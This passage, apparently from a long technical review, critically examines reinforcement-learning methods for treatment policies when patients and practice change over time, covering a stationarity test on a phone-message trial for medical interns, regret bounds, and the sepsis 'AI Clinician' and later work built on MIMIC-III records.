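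The theorem fits even the simple tolerance example poorly. After 200 strong doses, less than 2% of the original benefit remains. Further days add almost no information about how fast the benefit declines, so a longer record does not necessarily make the estimate more accurate.

OPEN provides no confidence interval and no bound δ on the probability of harm. Its proof, like SPIN's, does not bound the error for a finite record. Chandak and colleagues write that using OPEN unchanged in safety-critical settings would be "irresponsible". They describe a tough choice between older methods, whose confidence intervals assume stationarity, and a method that allows for change but has no confidence intervals.

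A hospital could still use OPEN as a warning. If a safety test approves a new plan but OPEN predicts that the plan will make later treatment less effective, the doctor has a reason to keep the old plan and investigate. Relying on a favourable forecast to adopt a plan would be unsafe, because OPEN does not bound the forecast's error. OPEN also only evaluates policies that somebody proposes. Chandak lists safely improving policies under active change as future work.

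## Testing for change in a phone-based health study

SPIN assumes that a trend continues, and OPEN assumes that change follows a fixed rule. Another approach still assumes stationarity, but only after testing the data for it and discarding any part that fails. Li and colleagues developed such a test and applied it to a trial of phone messages for medical interns. The final version of their paper appeared in the *Annals of Statistics* in 2025.

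### Weekly messages to medical interns

Doctors in the United States start their training with a year-long internship, during which depression is several times as common as in the general population. The 2018 Intern Health Study followed 1,565 interns for 26 weeks, as NeCamp, Sen and colleagues (2020) describe in *Assessing Real-Time Moderation for Developing Adaptive Mobile Health Interventions for Medical Interns*. A Fitbit wristband recorded the interns' steps and sleep, and an app asked for their mood every evening.

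Each week, the study assigned every intern at random to messages about mood, activity or sleep, or to no messages. In a message week, the app sent a message on about half the days. Some messages gave advice, and others summarised the intern's own data. Because each intern was randomised again every week, the study recorded what followed each kind of message in many circumstances.

Li and colleagues treat the trial as a decision process with one decision a week. The state is the intern's average steps, sleep and mood in the previous week, plus the average steps in the week before that. The action is to send activity messages or not, and the trial sent them with probability 1/4. The reward is the average daily step count in the coming week.

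Li and colleagues cite an earlier trial of HeartSteps, an app that suggests physical activity, as evidence that people stop reacting to repeated messages (*habituation*). NeCamp and colleagues tried to prevent habituation by alternating advice with personal data and by selecting messages so that an intern went 16 weeks on average without a repeat. The state does not include the number of past messages, so habituation would appear as a change in the transition and reward functions.

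Habituation may not have occurred in this trial. NeCamp and colleagues estimated that a week of activity messages increased an intern's daily steps by 165 if the intern had averaged 5,625 a day the week before, and decreased them by 60 if the intern had averaged 12,100. They found no strong evidence that the effects of messages changed over the six months. Their analysis pooled all specialties, so it could have missed a change in one of them.

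### Why the test uses the optimal Q-function

The optimal Q-function gives the best expected return achievable after each action in each state. Li and colleagues prove that when the sets of states and actions are finite, constant transitions and rewards make the Q-function of every fixed policy constant. This in turn makes the optimal Q-function constant, which makes the optimal policy constant.

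They test the optimal Q-function because the alternatives are harder to test. Testing the whole process requires comparing distributions of the next state, which here has four components. Testing every policy's Q-function requires covering a number of policies that grows exponentially with the number of states. The optimal policy is hard to test because it depends on the data in a very irregular way and may not be unique.

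The choice suits their purpose of learning a good policy, but it affects what a rejection means. Suppose every intern walks 500 fewer steps a day from November on, with or without messages. Both actions lose the same value, so the best rule for sending messages is unchanged, but the optimal Q-function has fallen and the test should reject. A detected change might therefore reflect new work schedules or the season, and is compatible with NeCamp and colleagues' finding that the effects of messages were stable.

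### Comparing the record before and after each date

The method estimates the Q-function by *fitted Q-iteration*. It starts from a Q-function of zero and repeatedly fits a regression. Each regression's target is the week's reward plus γ times the highest value the previous estimate assigns to the next state. The first round's estimate covers one week of steps, the second covers two, and so on.

To test a stretch of data from T₀ to T, the method splits it at each possible change point u and estimates one Q-function from the data before u and another from the data after it. The simplest of three test statistics is the largest value, over all u, of

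[√((u − T₀)(T − u)) / (T − T₀)] × average |Q̂ before u − Q̂ after u|,

where the average runs over all recorded states and actions. This is a *CUSUM* (cumulative sum) statistic, a standard tool for finding change points. The factor in front reduces the weight of splits near either end, where one of the two estimates rests on little data. In a 22-week record, a difference of 300 counts as 150 at week 11 but as only 103 at week 3. The method excludes splits very close to the ends altogether. The other two statistics use the largest difference in any state in place of the average, and one of them also divides by the standard error.

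Even without any change, the two estimates will differ by chance, and the largest of many such differences can be considerable. A *multiplier bootstrap* determines how large it can be. For each week, the method computes how far the reward plus the discounted value of the next state deviates from the estimated Q-value. It multiplies each deviation by a new random number from a standard normal distribution and calculates the test statistic that this noise alone would produce. The simulations repeat this 2,000 times. If fewer than 5% of the artificial statistics exceed the real one, the test rejects stationarity.

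The Bellman equation implies that these deviations average zero given everything that happened before, so successive weeks need not be independent. This is an advantage over SPIN's bootstrap, which assumes independent noise, but it holds only if the state contains everything relevant to the future.

The proof also assumes that in every state the best action is better than the next best by a minimum margin. This assumption probably fails for the interns. The estimates of NeCamp and colleagues imply that activity messages help below about 10,600 steps a day and do harm above it, so near that level sending them makes hardly any difference. Li and colleagues write that splitting the data would allow a weaker assumption, but the test would lose some of its ability to detect changes.

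### Finding the latest stable stretch

To learn a policy for future use, the method needs recent data that all come from one process. It tests the last few weeks for change, then slightly longer stretches, until the test rejects stationarity. It learns from the longest stretch tested before that rejection, or from the whole record if the test never rejects.

For interns in emergency medicine, the test accepted the last six weeks of a 22-week record and rejected at the next step, so the policy was based on data from about mid-October onwards. In paediatrics it accepted the last five weeks, and in family practice it never rejected.

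### Error rates in simulations

In the main simulations, 25 or 100 people each made 100 decisions, and the process changed at the midpoint, either suddenly or smoothly. Li and colleagues report that all three statistics kept false alarms at the intended 5% level. *Power*, the probability of detecting a real change, rose with the number of people and the amount of data from before the change, and was lower for smooth changes. The estimated change points clustered around the true one, with more spread when the change was smooth and there were only 25 people.

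The paper plots the rates as curves. Each rate comes from 100 repetitions, so a true false-alarm rate of 5% could easily appear as anything from 1% to 9%.

An earlier version of the paper describes a simulation modelled on the interns, with 100 people, 50 weeks and a change at week 25. The test raised too many false alarms when the tested stretch began exactly at the change. Li and colleagues explain that people's states in the first weeks after a change are still typical of the old process. The false-alarm rate was correct for stretches that began five weeks later, and most estimates put the change near week 30 instead of week 25. This delay is small in a 50-week record, but it is about as long as the entire stretch that the method kept for the real interns in paediatrics.

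### Results in three specialties

Li and colleagues learned policies from the first 22 weeks and evaluated them on the last four. The table gives the estimated daily steps for γ = 0.9 before the slash and for γ = 0.95 after it.

| Specialty | Interns | Policy from latest stable stretch | Policy from all 22 weeks | Trial's random schedule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency | 141 | 8,237 / 8,296 | 8,108 / 8,128 | 7,824 / 7,777 |
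| Paediatrics | 211 | 7,883 / 7,849 | 7,925 / 7,960 | 7,731 / 7,721 |
| Family practice | 125 | 8,063 / 7,984 | 8,063 / 7,984 | 7,968 / 7,967 |

The introduction to the earlier version mentions an average gain of 100 steps a day in some specialties, but the final version omits this figure. Compared with learning from all the data, the method gained about 130 to 170 steps in emergency medicine, lost about 40 to 110 in paediatrics and made no difference in family practice. The average gain across the three groups, weighted by the number of interns, is 19 steps with γ = 0.9 and less than one step with γ = 0.95.

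Li and colleagues suggest that the paediatric interns went through two changes and that the second roughly reversed the first. If so, the oldest data would resemble the newest, and discarding the oldest would waste useful information. This is plausible, but chance could also explain the loss, as it could the gain in emergency medicine.

No intern received messages under the learned policies, so the figures are estimates from *fitted Q-evaluation*, which works like fitted Q-iteration but follows the given policy instead of the best action. The last four weeks contain 564 intern-weeks in emergency medicine, of which about 141 had activity messages. Weekly averages in the whole trial had a standard deviation of 3,285 steps, so a simple comparison of weeks with and without messages would have a standard error of about 320. Fitted Q-evaluation should be more precise because it takes each intern's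 recent activity into account, but the paper's table gives no margins of error. A gain of 170 steps also looks large next to the effects NeCamp and colleagues found. Activity messages achieved about that much among inactive interns compared with no messages, whereas the two policies differ only in when they send them.

The evaluation itself assumes stationarity. Li and colleagues assume no change during the last four weeks, 1 to 28 December, which included Christmas. They also estimate a discounted return with no end date. The first four weeks make up only 34% of its total weight when γ = 0.9 and 19% when γ = 0.95. The rest is an extrapolation that assumes interns continue to respond as they did in December.

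### Can the test support a safety guarantee?

Li and colleagues recommend choosing a learning algorithm by first testing for stationarity, then using standard methods if the test does not reject it and methods for changing environments if it does. A similar procedure is much riskier for a safety guarantee, as when a hospital tests its records and applies a method such as the Seldonian algorithm if the test does not reject stationarity.

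The test limits the rate of false alarms to 5%, but it doesn't limit how often it misses a real change. Missing a change is the dangerous error, since a false alarm only wastes data. With 180 days of outcomes and a standard deviation of 0.2, as in the SPIN example, a comparison of the two halves at the 5% level would miss a 0.05 drop in performance at the midpoint about 61% of the time.

To support a guarantee, the test must reverse the burden of proof. The analyst would assume that the patient has changed until the data show, with high confidence, that any change is smaller than some tolerance. The analyst would then subtract an allowance for that tolerance from the performance limit. This requires a lot of data. Even if the two halves of the 180-day record had the same average, the analyst could rule out only drops larger than about 0.05.

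In the intern data for paediatrics, the test rejected stationarity over stretches of intermediate length but not over the longest ones. Li and colleagues explain that two opposite changes within a stretch can produce a small CUSUM statistic, because no single split separates the old process from the new. Someone who tested only the whole record would have concluded that nothing had changed. A patient who was ill for some weeks in the middle of a record could cause the same mistake.

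Many of the p-values in family practice were close to 1, but they are not necessarily strong evidence of stationarity. The method combines the p-values from several runs with different random seeds in a way that pushes insignificant values upwards. In the setting used for the simulations, it takes the 10th percentile of the p-values and multiplies it by ten, so the combined p-value can be 1 even when a tenth of the runs had p-values of 0.1 or less. Family practice also had the fewest interns of the three groups, so the test probably had less power there.

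Even a perfect test for change in the optimal Q-function could miss changes that affect a safety guarantee, because the guarantee compares a new policy with the doctor's, and either may be far from optimal. Suppose two conditions have the same outlook under the best dose, but a wrong dose is harmless in one and dangerous in the other. If patients begin to enter the dangerous condition more often, the optimal Q-function doesn't change, because it assumes the best dose from then on. But any policy that sometimes gives the wrong dose performs worse.

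The optimal Q-function also covers only the reward. Activity messages seem to have affected mood as well as steps. In an exploratory analysis, NeCamp and colleagues estimated that the messages lowered average mood by 0.14 points if it had been 9 the week before. A rule that maximises steps ignores this effect, and a test based on steps may not detect a change in it. To limit harm to mood, an analyst would need a separate mood score, like the one for low glucose, and would have to test whether its expected value under both policies had changed.

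If the test rejects stationarity, the analyst discards the older data, which widens the margin on every confidence limit. In emergency medicine, where six of 22 weeks of data remain, a margin based on the standard deviation becomes 1.9 times as wide. This is tolerable for the interns because 141 people still provide 846 intern-weeks, but a single insulin patient with six weeks of records has only 42 days of data.

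The limits need a further correction because the method chose this stretch of weeks for its apparent stability, much as an algorithm may pick a plan because it looks good. One remedy is again to split the data, using half of the interns to choose the stretch and the other half to calculate the limits, but a single patient's record can't be split this way. The analyst could also divide δ among all the stretches the method might have chosen, as the Seldonian algorithm does with its 27 plans. Dividing a total δ of 0.05 among the interns' roughly 15 possible stretches makes the margin about 65% wider, so for emergency medicine it would be roughly three times the margin from a fixed 22-week record. The correction accounts only for the choice of stretch, and an undetected drift within the stretch would still invalidate the guarantee for the future.

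The test also uses only past data, and the new policy may itself cause a change later. During the trial, interns received activity messages in about one week in four, so a typical intern had received about 14 by week 17. A learned policy might send these messages every week to inactive interns, who would then reach the same number after four weeks. If habituation depends on the number of messages, it would set in much sooner than expected from the trial data. Adding a count of recent messages to the state would help.

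### Detecting change during treatment

An algorithm that keeps collecting data can repeat the test. Li and colleagues simulated this with 200 people and 200 further decisions for each person. The effect of treatment reversed about every 50 decisions. After every 15 decisions, the algorithm tested for a change and learned a new policy from the latest stable stretch of data. It achieved much higher average rewards than an algorithm that used all past data, and usually did at least as well as competing methods for changing environments.

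One of these competing methods tests for changes in the overall distribution of states and rewards. It can wrongly flag a change in the decision-maker's habits, such as a new preference for one dose, as a change in the process.

Testing for change during use still leaves a delay before the change is detected. In this simulation, a treatment that used to help would do harm immediately after a change, and the algorithm would keep recommending it at least until the next test. That delay is probably acceptable for messages about exercise, but a patient taking insulin could be seriously harmed before the change is detected.

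Bui, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Q-Learning with Shift-Aware Upper Confidence Bound in Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning*, propose an algorithm that reacts to every single observation. It adds a bonus to the estimated value of each action, which encourages the algorithm to try actions it knows little about. The bonus is proportional to

1 / (p √t),

where t is the number of times the algorithm has taken the action in that state, and p measures how well the latest transition fits a model of recent ones. If the environment changes, surprising transitions make p small and the bonus large. Suppose p falls from 0.8 to 0.1 for an action that the algorithm has tried 100 times. The bonus becomes eight times as large, as if the algorithm had tried the action only once or twice. Once the model has adapted to the new process, p recovers and the algorithm explores less.

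Bui and colleagues report that the shift-aware algorithm performed better than the same algorithm without the adjustment in several standard test problems and in a simulated task of allocating COVID-19 patients to hospitals. But it responds to change by becoming more likely to try other actions. For insulin, this would mean experimenting with doses just when the patient had begun to respond differently. A safe policy improvement method such as SPIN instead returns to the doctor's plan when it can no longer show that its own plan is safe.

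### Why a bound on regret is not a bound on harm

The theoretical result for the shift-aware algorithm concerns *regret*, the total shortfall from the best possible policy:

Regret(K) = Σ (V*ₖ − Vₖ),

where the sum runs over K episodes, V*ₖ is the best expected return in the process as it is during episode k, and Vₖ is the expected return of the policy the algorithm uses. Bui and colleagues prove that, with one change in the transitions, regret grows at most in proportion to

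√(H⁵(1 + ε)² |S||A| K log(|S||A|KH/δ)),

with H decisions per episode, |S| states, |A| actions and an error of ε in the model behind p. Apart from the logarithm, the bound grows with the square root of K, so the average shortfall per episode shrinks towards zero.

An algorithm can have low total regret and still severely harm individual patients. Suppose the best treatment scores 10 for each of 1,000 patients. An algorithm that scores 9.9 for every patient has a regret of 100, and so does one that scores 10 for 998 patients and −40 for the other two. A doctor would reject the second algorithm, but a regret bound doesn't distinguish it from the first.

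Regret also measures the distance from the best policy, which nobody knows, whereas a safe policy improvement guarantee compares the new policy with existing treatment. A hospital that always keeps a mediocre but acceptable plan never falls below its baseline, yet its regret grows with every patient. An algorithm with low total regret may still have treated its first hundred patients much worse than their doctors would have.

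The bound may not limit regret over the length of a real treatment. With three doses a day and rewards between 0 and 1, regret can never exceed 3 per day. For ten glucose states, five possible doses and δ = 0.05, the bound stays above this maximum for about 24,500 days, or 67 years, even with a perfect model and a constant of proportionality of 1.

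## Sepsis treatment policies learned from old hospital records

In the diabetes simulations and the trial with interns, a computer chose the treatments at random, so the researchers knew the probability of each choice. Researchers who use ordinary hospital records don't know these probabilities, because doctors chose each treatment for reasons that were only partly recorded. The doctors also often made these choices a decade or more before anyone used the data to learn a policy.

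Sepsis, a severe infection that causes life-threatening organ failure, has become the standard example. Besides antibiotics, treatment usually includes intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure by constricting blood vessels. Too little treatment leaves the organs short of blood, while excess fluid collects in the tissues and can damage organs. Doctors disagree about the right balance, so the records contain many treatments for apparently similar patients, and an algorithm can compare their outcomes.

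### The AI Clinician

In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) presented a policy that recommends doses of fluids and vasopressors every four hours. They learned it from 17,083 intensive-care admissions to one Boston teaching hospital between 2001 and 2012, recorded in the public database MIMIC-III. They tested it on 79,073 admissions to 128 intensive-care units across the United States between 2003 and 2016, recorded in Philips's eRI database.

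Each four-hour summary of a patient covers 48 variables, including age, blood pressure and laboratory results. A clustering algorithm sorted similar summaries into 750 groups, and each group is one state. Fluids and vasopressors each have five dose levels, which gives 25 possible actions. The levels range from none to more than 530 mL in four hours for fluids, and from none to more than 0.45 micrograms per kilogram per minute for vasopressors. The reward is +100 if the patient is alive after 90 days and −100 if not, with no intermediate rewards, and γ is 0.99.

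Komorowski and colleagues estimated the transition probabilities by counting how often each action led from one state to another. They ignored transitions that occurred fewer than five times, which restricts the policy to treatments that doctors gave reasonably often. They then computed the policy with the highest expected return in this estimated process. The resulting policy, the AI Clinician, gives less fluid and more vasopressor than the doctors did. Patients in the test data received vasopressors 17% of the time, and would have received them 30% of the time under the AI Clinician.

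### How confidence bounds selected the policy

Komorowski and colleagues estimated the AI Clinician's performance without using it to treat patients. They used weighted importance sampling, which divides by the sum of the patients' weights, reducing variance but introducing some bias. The policy recommends a single action in each state, so a patient's weight would fall to zero if the doctor chose a different action even once. To avoid this, they evaluated a softened policy that takes the recommended action 99% of the time and splits the remaining 1% among the other actions.

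The researchers repeated the procedure 500 times. Each time, they drew a random 80% of the Boston admissions, formed new clusters, learned a policy and evaluated it on the other 20%. They resampled whole patients (a bootstrap) to estimate a 95% lower limit on each policy's value, then selected the policy with the highest lower limit. Once they had built more than a few candidates, the highest lower limit exceeded the 95% upper limit for the doctors' policy.

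In the eRI data, the selected policy had a median estimated value of 84.5, compared with 56.9 for the doctors. The size of this difference is a reason for caution. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, give an approximate conversion from value to mortality m:

V ≈ γᵀ × 100 (1 − 2m),

where T is the number of steps. With 14 steps, about the average in the Boston data, a value of 56.9 corresponds to a mortality of 17%, close to the 16.4% of patients in the test data who died in hospital. A value of 84.5 corresponds to between 1% and 2%. It is hard to believe that better doses of two familiar treatments would prevent nine in ten deaths from sepsis.

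### What the bounds covered

The bootstrap measures how much the estimate would vary if chance had brought other patients to the same hospitals in the same years. Its 95% limits therefore support a conclusion about the past, that the AI Clinician would have achieved a higher average return than the doctors among patients like those in the records. This conclusion assumes that the recorded state contains everything that influenced both treatment and survival, and that the bootstrap approximation is good.

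Selection weakens the limits from the Boston data, because the highest of 500 lower limits is probably high partly by luck. Correcting for this by dividing δ among the candidates, as the diabetes algorithm did with its 27 plans, would have required a failure probability of 0.0001 for each. The eRI test avoids the problem because those patients' data were not used in the selection.

The limits also depend on how the clustering algorithm grouped the patients, a source of uncertainty that a bootstrap within one clustering misses. Komorowski and colleagues kept the AI policy fixed and estimated the doctors' policy from 500 different clusterings. The AI policy's lower limit exceeded the doctors' upper limit in 66.4% of the clusterings. In the other third, data from the same patients and treatments did not show with the stated confidence that the AI policy was better.

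The split into training and validation data was random, so a policy learned partly from patients of 2011 could be validated on patients from 2003. The eRI test used other hospitals, but most of its years overlap with the Boston data. The test is therefore good evidence that the estimated advantage was not peculiar to one hospital, but much weaker evidence that it would last. Komorowski and colleagues also excluded 331 of the 459 units in eRI because their records of fluids and vasopressors were too sparse. They did this by hospital and year because recording practices can change. That is sensible for estimating the effect of a drug, but it removes some of the change that a policy in daily use would encounter. The database is not fully public, according to Imperial College London's code page, *The AI Clinician*, so other researchers cannot fully repeat the test.

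Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) reply to critics in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. They describe their work as a proof of concept and say they did not set out to publish a device that would improve outcomes "across all hospitals and forever". They also acknowledge that the estimator and its confidence interval may be biased.

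### What changed after doctors made the records

The claim that the AI Clinician is better than doctors is based on a comparison with doctors from 2001 to 2016, and medical practice has changed. In 2008 the Surviving Sepsis Campaign, which publishes the international guidelines, recommended either norepinephrine or dopamine as the first vasopressor, but from 2012 it recommended norepinephrine. In 2016 it strongly recommended at least 30 mL of fluid per kilogram in the first three hours, and in 2021 it downgraded this to a weak recommendation. *Artificial intelligence in health care*, a paper on accountability that uses the AI Clinician as its example, adds that doctors are also moving away from using the same blood-pressure target for everyone.

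Such changes in doctors' habits don't affect how patients respond to each dose, but they move the baseline. Suppose 15% of patients would die under the learned policy, and 20% died under doctors' care in 2010. If better habits have since reduced the doctors' figure to 14%, the claim that the policy is no worse than current care is now false, even though the policy would perform exactly as predicted. SPIN forecasts the performance of a doctor's fixed plan, but a hospital's baseline comes from many doctors whose treatment changes as they read new guidelines.

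Patients' responses can change too, because the AI Clinician recommends doses for only two of the treatments they receive. Other care, such as antibiotics, ventilation and nursing, affects the transition probabilities. If patients start to receive the right antibiotic two hours earlier, the same vasopressor dose in the same recorded state leads to recovery more often.

The AI Clinician, like SPIBB, pools all years, so such an improvement can also distort its comparison of treatments. In an invented example, mortality in one state is 30% in the early years and 20% in the later years, and vasopressors have no effect. Doctors give them to 20% of patients in the early years and 60% in the later years. With equal numbers of patients in both periods, pooled mortality is 22.5% with vasopressors and 26.7% without them. The drug appears to reduce mortality only because more of the patients who received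 it were treated in the later years, when care in general was better. An analyst who knew the year of each admission could correct this mistake, but the public version of MIMIC-III hides the true admission dates to protect patients' privacy.

The definition of sepsis changed in 2016, after the Boston records ended. Komorowski and colleagues applied the new definition, Sepsis-3, to every patient in both databases. It requires a suspected infection, which they inferred from a prescription for antibiotics together with a sample sent for testing. If staff begin to order both for less severely ill patients, more mild cases will count as sepsis even though the definition hasn't changed. American hospitals have had a reason to act sooner since 2015, when the public insurer Medicare began to measure their compliance with a standard of early sepsis care.

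Hospitals also replace their computer systems. Komorowski and colleagues found more than 10,000 different text labels for norepinephrine prescriptions in eRI, and some hospitals connected their pharmacy systems to the database later than others or not at all. If a new system fails to transmit the infusion rate, a patient on a high dose appears to be stable without treatment, and the policy may base its recommendation on that error.

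Both databases end before COVID-19. Many patients with severe COVID-19 received antibiotics and had samples taken, so they could meet the criteria for sepsis and be assigned to one of the 750 states. The records contain no evidence of whether these patients respond to fluids as earlier patients in the same states did.

### Measured losses in prediction

Researchers have measured how change over time affects models that predict a patient's outcome or raise an alarm. These models don't choose treatments, but they use the same kinds of records as treatment policies.

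The closest evidence comes from MIMIC-III itself. *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records* (Bret Nestor and colleagues, 2019) used the true year of each admission, obtained with permission, to train models on earlier years and test them on later ones. All the models became less accurate, especially after 2008, when the hospital changed its record-keeping system. The study measured accuracy by AUROC, which for predicting deaths is the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a patient who dies than to one who survives. Guessing scores 0.5. For random forests, a common type of model, the AUROC fell by 0.29 for predicting deaths and by 0.10 for predicting long stays.

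Much of this loss came from the way the system stored the data. When Nestor and colleagues combined the raw entries into clinical concepts, so that different codes for heart rate became one variable, the losses shrank to 0.06 and 0.03. The AI Clinician also uses clinical variables chosen by experts, so the smaller figures probably better reflect its exposure. But they can't be converted into a change in mortality, because a predictor can lose accuracy without changing which dose is best, and a small error in the state can change the recommended dose from none to a high one.

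In April 2020, the University of Michigan's hospital switched off a sepsis alert made by the software company Epic because it was producing too many alerts during the pandemic. Andrew Wong and colleagues later examined the same alert at 24 hospitals in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals Before and During the COVID-19 Pandemic*. Daily alerts rose by 43% while the number of patients fell by 35%, so alerts per patient more than doubled. These figures measure workload, not accuracy, and some of the extra alerts must have been justified, since COVID-19 can cause sepsis. But the figures show that an unaltered model's output can change abruptly when a hospital admits different patients.

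If a system sends too many alerts, the hospital notices within days. It would be much harder to notice that a treatment policy recommends slightly wrong doses for severely ill patients, because many of these patients die even with good treatment.

### Hidden differences between patients

The AI Clinician could be wrong even if nothing had changed since 2001. A doctor at the bedside bases treatment partly on things the record omits, such as a patient's colour or confusion. If these also predict death, they are *unmeasured confounders*.

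Suppose half the patients with the same recorded state look very ill, but nobody records this. Without vasopressors, 40% of them die, compared with 10% of the others. Vasopressors reduce both death rates by a quarter. Doctors give them to 80% of the patients who look very ill and to 20% of the rest. In the records, mortality is therefore 25.5% with vasopressors and 16% without them, so the drug appears to raise mortality even though it lowers it in both groups. Data from a hundred times as many patients would give the same result with narrower confidence limits. Importance sampling doesn't correct this bias either, because its weights depend only on the recorded state.

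Gottesman and colleagues saw something similar when they applied a standard learning algorithm to the records of 19,275 sepsis patients in MIMIC-III. The algorithm tended to recommend minimal treatment for the patients with the worst organ failure. Doctors had treated nearly all such patients aggressively, and many had died. Because the algorithm had almost no data on what happens without treatment, it assigned that rarely tried option a higher value than aggressive treatment, which had a known poor record.

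Komorowski and colleagues restricted the AI Clinician to fairly common treatments, which should prevent the most extreme cases of this. In 513 of the 750 states, more than 5% of the recorded decisions matched the recommendation, but in the other 237 the recommended treatment was rare. Excluding rare treatments also does not address confounding among common ones, as in the vasopressor example.

In a simulator, researchers can check a policy's estimated performance against its true performance. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) describes an experiment by Oberst and Sontag in which an algorithm learned a policy from simulated sepsis records that omitted some information. Weighted importance sampling and a model fitted to the records both gave optimistic estimates. The policy performed poorly when the researchers ran it in the simulator, even though the simulated patients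 had not changed.

As a different check, Komorowski and colleagues simulated 2.5 million patients using their estimated transition probabilities and the doctors' policy. Mortality was 22.47% in the simulation and 22.5% in the data. This confirms that the model reproduces outcomes under the doctors' policy, but it is little evidence about another policy, because a model with the confounded figures above would also reproduce the overall mortality.

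### Few patients whose care matched

As with a week of insulin doses, few records match a new policy over many decisions. If doctors agreed with the policy at half of all decisions, independently each time, one patient in 16,384 would match at all 14 steps, or about five of the 79,073 patients in the test data. Softening the policy gives the other patients some weight, but very little. If the doctor was equally likely to choose the policy's action or the mismatched one, a patient with one mismatch gets about 1/2,400 of the weight of a patient with none.

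Agreement isn't independent from one step to the next. The treatment of a patient who needs neither drug may match the policy at every step, so the patients who count most in the estimate can be the healthier ones. Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, noticed evidence of this in the published results, where a policy of never giving either drug scored higher than the doctors in most of the 500 models.

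Komorowski and colleagues replied that the estimate for the zero-drug policy uses only patients who received no drugs, and these are the healthiest patients. They added that the AI Clinician is different because it recommends more vasopressor than the doctors gave. Their reply refutes the suggestion that the AI Clinician simply avoids treatment, but they also concede that the estimator can rank a dangerous policy above the doctors because of which patients it counts. To show that this selection didn't favour the AI Clinician, researchers would have to compare how ill the heavily weighted patients were with how ill the rest were.

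Jeter and colleagues' own reconstruction is less convincing. They built a model with one-hour time steps from the records of 5,366 patients, all of whom had received both drugs, and showed a patient whose blood pressure stayed low for hours while the model recommended no treatment. Komorowski and colleagues fairly object that one patient under a different model is weak evidence about theirs, and that the patient's doctors had also tolerated the low pressure, probably for some unrecorded reason.

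Gottesman and colleagues measured how unstable such estimates are by randomly dividing their data 50 times. The unweighted estimates spanned a range many orders of magnitude wider than the possible range of −100 to 100. A fitted model gave a value of about 70, although 50 would already have meant that nobody died. One method that combined weights with a model ranked the learned policy above the doctors' policy, but the advantage disappeared under a weighted method without the model. Repeating the clustering with 100 clusters but a different random start produced the same recommended treatment in only 26% of cases.

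The original paper also reported that mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses were close to the recommended ones. This result is less informative than it sounds, because the sickest patients receive the largest doses, and larger doses can differ more from the recommendation. Komorowski and colleagues point out in their reply that the published comparison also averaged the differences over a patient's stay, so someone who received a litre more than recommended and later a litre less counted as a perfect match.

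### Survival as the only reward

Because the reward arrives only at the end, the AI Clinician gets no direct signal that very low blood pressure is dangerous. Jeter and colleagues consider this a serious fault and add that four-hour steps make it worse. Within one step, a patient's blood pressure can collapse and then recover after a doctor gives vasopressors. The record then shows a patient with normal average pressure who received vasopressors and survived, so the algorithm may learn to give vasopressors to patients with normal pressure.

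Komorowski and colleagues accept that four-hour time steps are coarse but defend basing the reward on survival. They cite trials in which treatments improved blood pressure, urine output or oxygen levels but reduced long-term survival. An algorithm rewarded for better readings might repeat those mistakes. This is a strong argument against replacing survival with short-term targets, but a weaker one against fixed limits on doses that doctors would consider dangerous.

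Some of the same researchers later tried such limits. In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (2022), Paul Festor and colleagues defined four hazardous situations. The AI Clinician made fewer hazardous recommendations than doctors in three of them, and there was no significant difference in the fourth. The researchers then retrained it with a reward that discouraged such recommendations, which made it safer without reducing its estimated performance. This kind of check doesn't depend on importance sampling, because it only counts how often a policy makes recommendations defined as hazardous. But it protects only against hazards defined in advance, and it relies on the recorded state being correct.

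Yu and Huang (2023), in *Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment*, instead use an algorithm to infer the weights of several short-term rewards from MIMIC-III. The rewards include changes in organ-failure scores and in the blood's oxygen level, which their analysis identified as one of the best indicators of mortality. A good indicator of mortality may still be a poor treatment target, and Komorowski and colleagues give oxygen as an example of a reading that can improve while survival worsens. Rewards inferred from past treatment also reflect the priorities behind that treatment.

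### Newer algorithms, the same old patients

Researchers have kept improving the algorithms on the same database. Böck, Malle and colleagues (2022), in *Superhuman performance on sepsis MIMIC-III data by distributional reinforcement learning*, responded to several criticisms of the AI Clinician. They shortened the steps to one hour, chose the clustering without looking at the learned policy's results, and modelled the whole distribution of returns rather than only the average. They built a simulator from the recorded transitions instead of using importance sampling, because too few patients were treated as the learned policy recommends. They report a recovery rate more than three percentage points above the doctors'.

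This kind of simulator can generate any number of matching patients, but it learns their responses from the records. If confounding makes vasopressors look harmful in the data, they will also harm the simulated patients. If responses to treatment have changed since the records were made, the simulated patients will still respond in the old way. The "superhuman" result therefore applies to a model of one Boston hospital before 2013.

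*From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment* (Wanjari, 2026) addresses the tendency to overestimate the value of actions that are rare in the data. The method measures the distance from each combination of patient and dose to its ten nearest neighbours in the records and reduces the reward when that distance is large. On MIMIC-III, the resulting policy agreed with doctors in 64% of all decisions, compared with 69% for the same algorithm without the penalty. In the last steps of a patient's stay, however, the penalty raised agreement from 75% to 86%.

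Agreement with doctors suggests that a policy avoids extreme errors, but it doesn't measure whether patients would live longer. Wanjari also reports a small improvement over the doctors in estimated value, but the estimate comes from the learning algorithm itself. The penalty addresses the shift that a new policy causes, but it cannot detect a change in patients. A dose that doctors gave thousands of times in 2005 has close neighbours in the data and receives little or no penalty, even if its effect is different today.

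Learning from more recent data reduces this problem. In an abstract for the *40th International Symposium on Intensive Care & Emergency Medicine*, Brant, Kennedy and colleagues (2021) applied a design much like the AI Clinician's to data from 14 Pennsylvania hospitals between 2013 and 2017.

### When to start vasopressin

*Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, published in JAMA in 2025 by Alexandre Kalimouttou and colleagues, addresses the much narrower question of when to start the drug vasopressin. In septic shock, the stage of sepsis in which blood pressure stays low despite fluids, patients usually receive norepinephrine first, and doctors may add vasopressin as a second vasopressor. The team learned a rule from 3,608 patients at five Californian hospitals between 2012 and 2023. They evaluated it on 628 further patients from the same data and on 10,217 patients at 227 other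 American hospitals.

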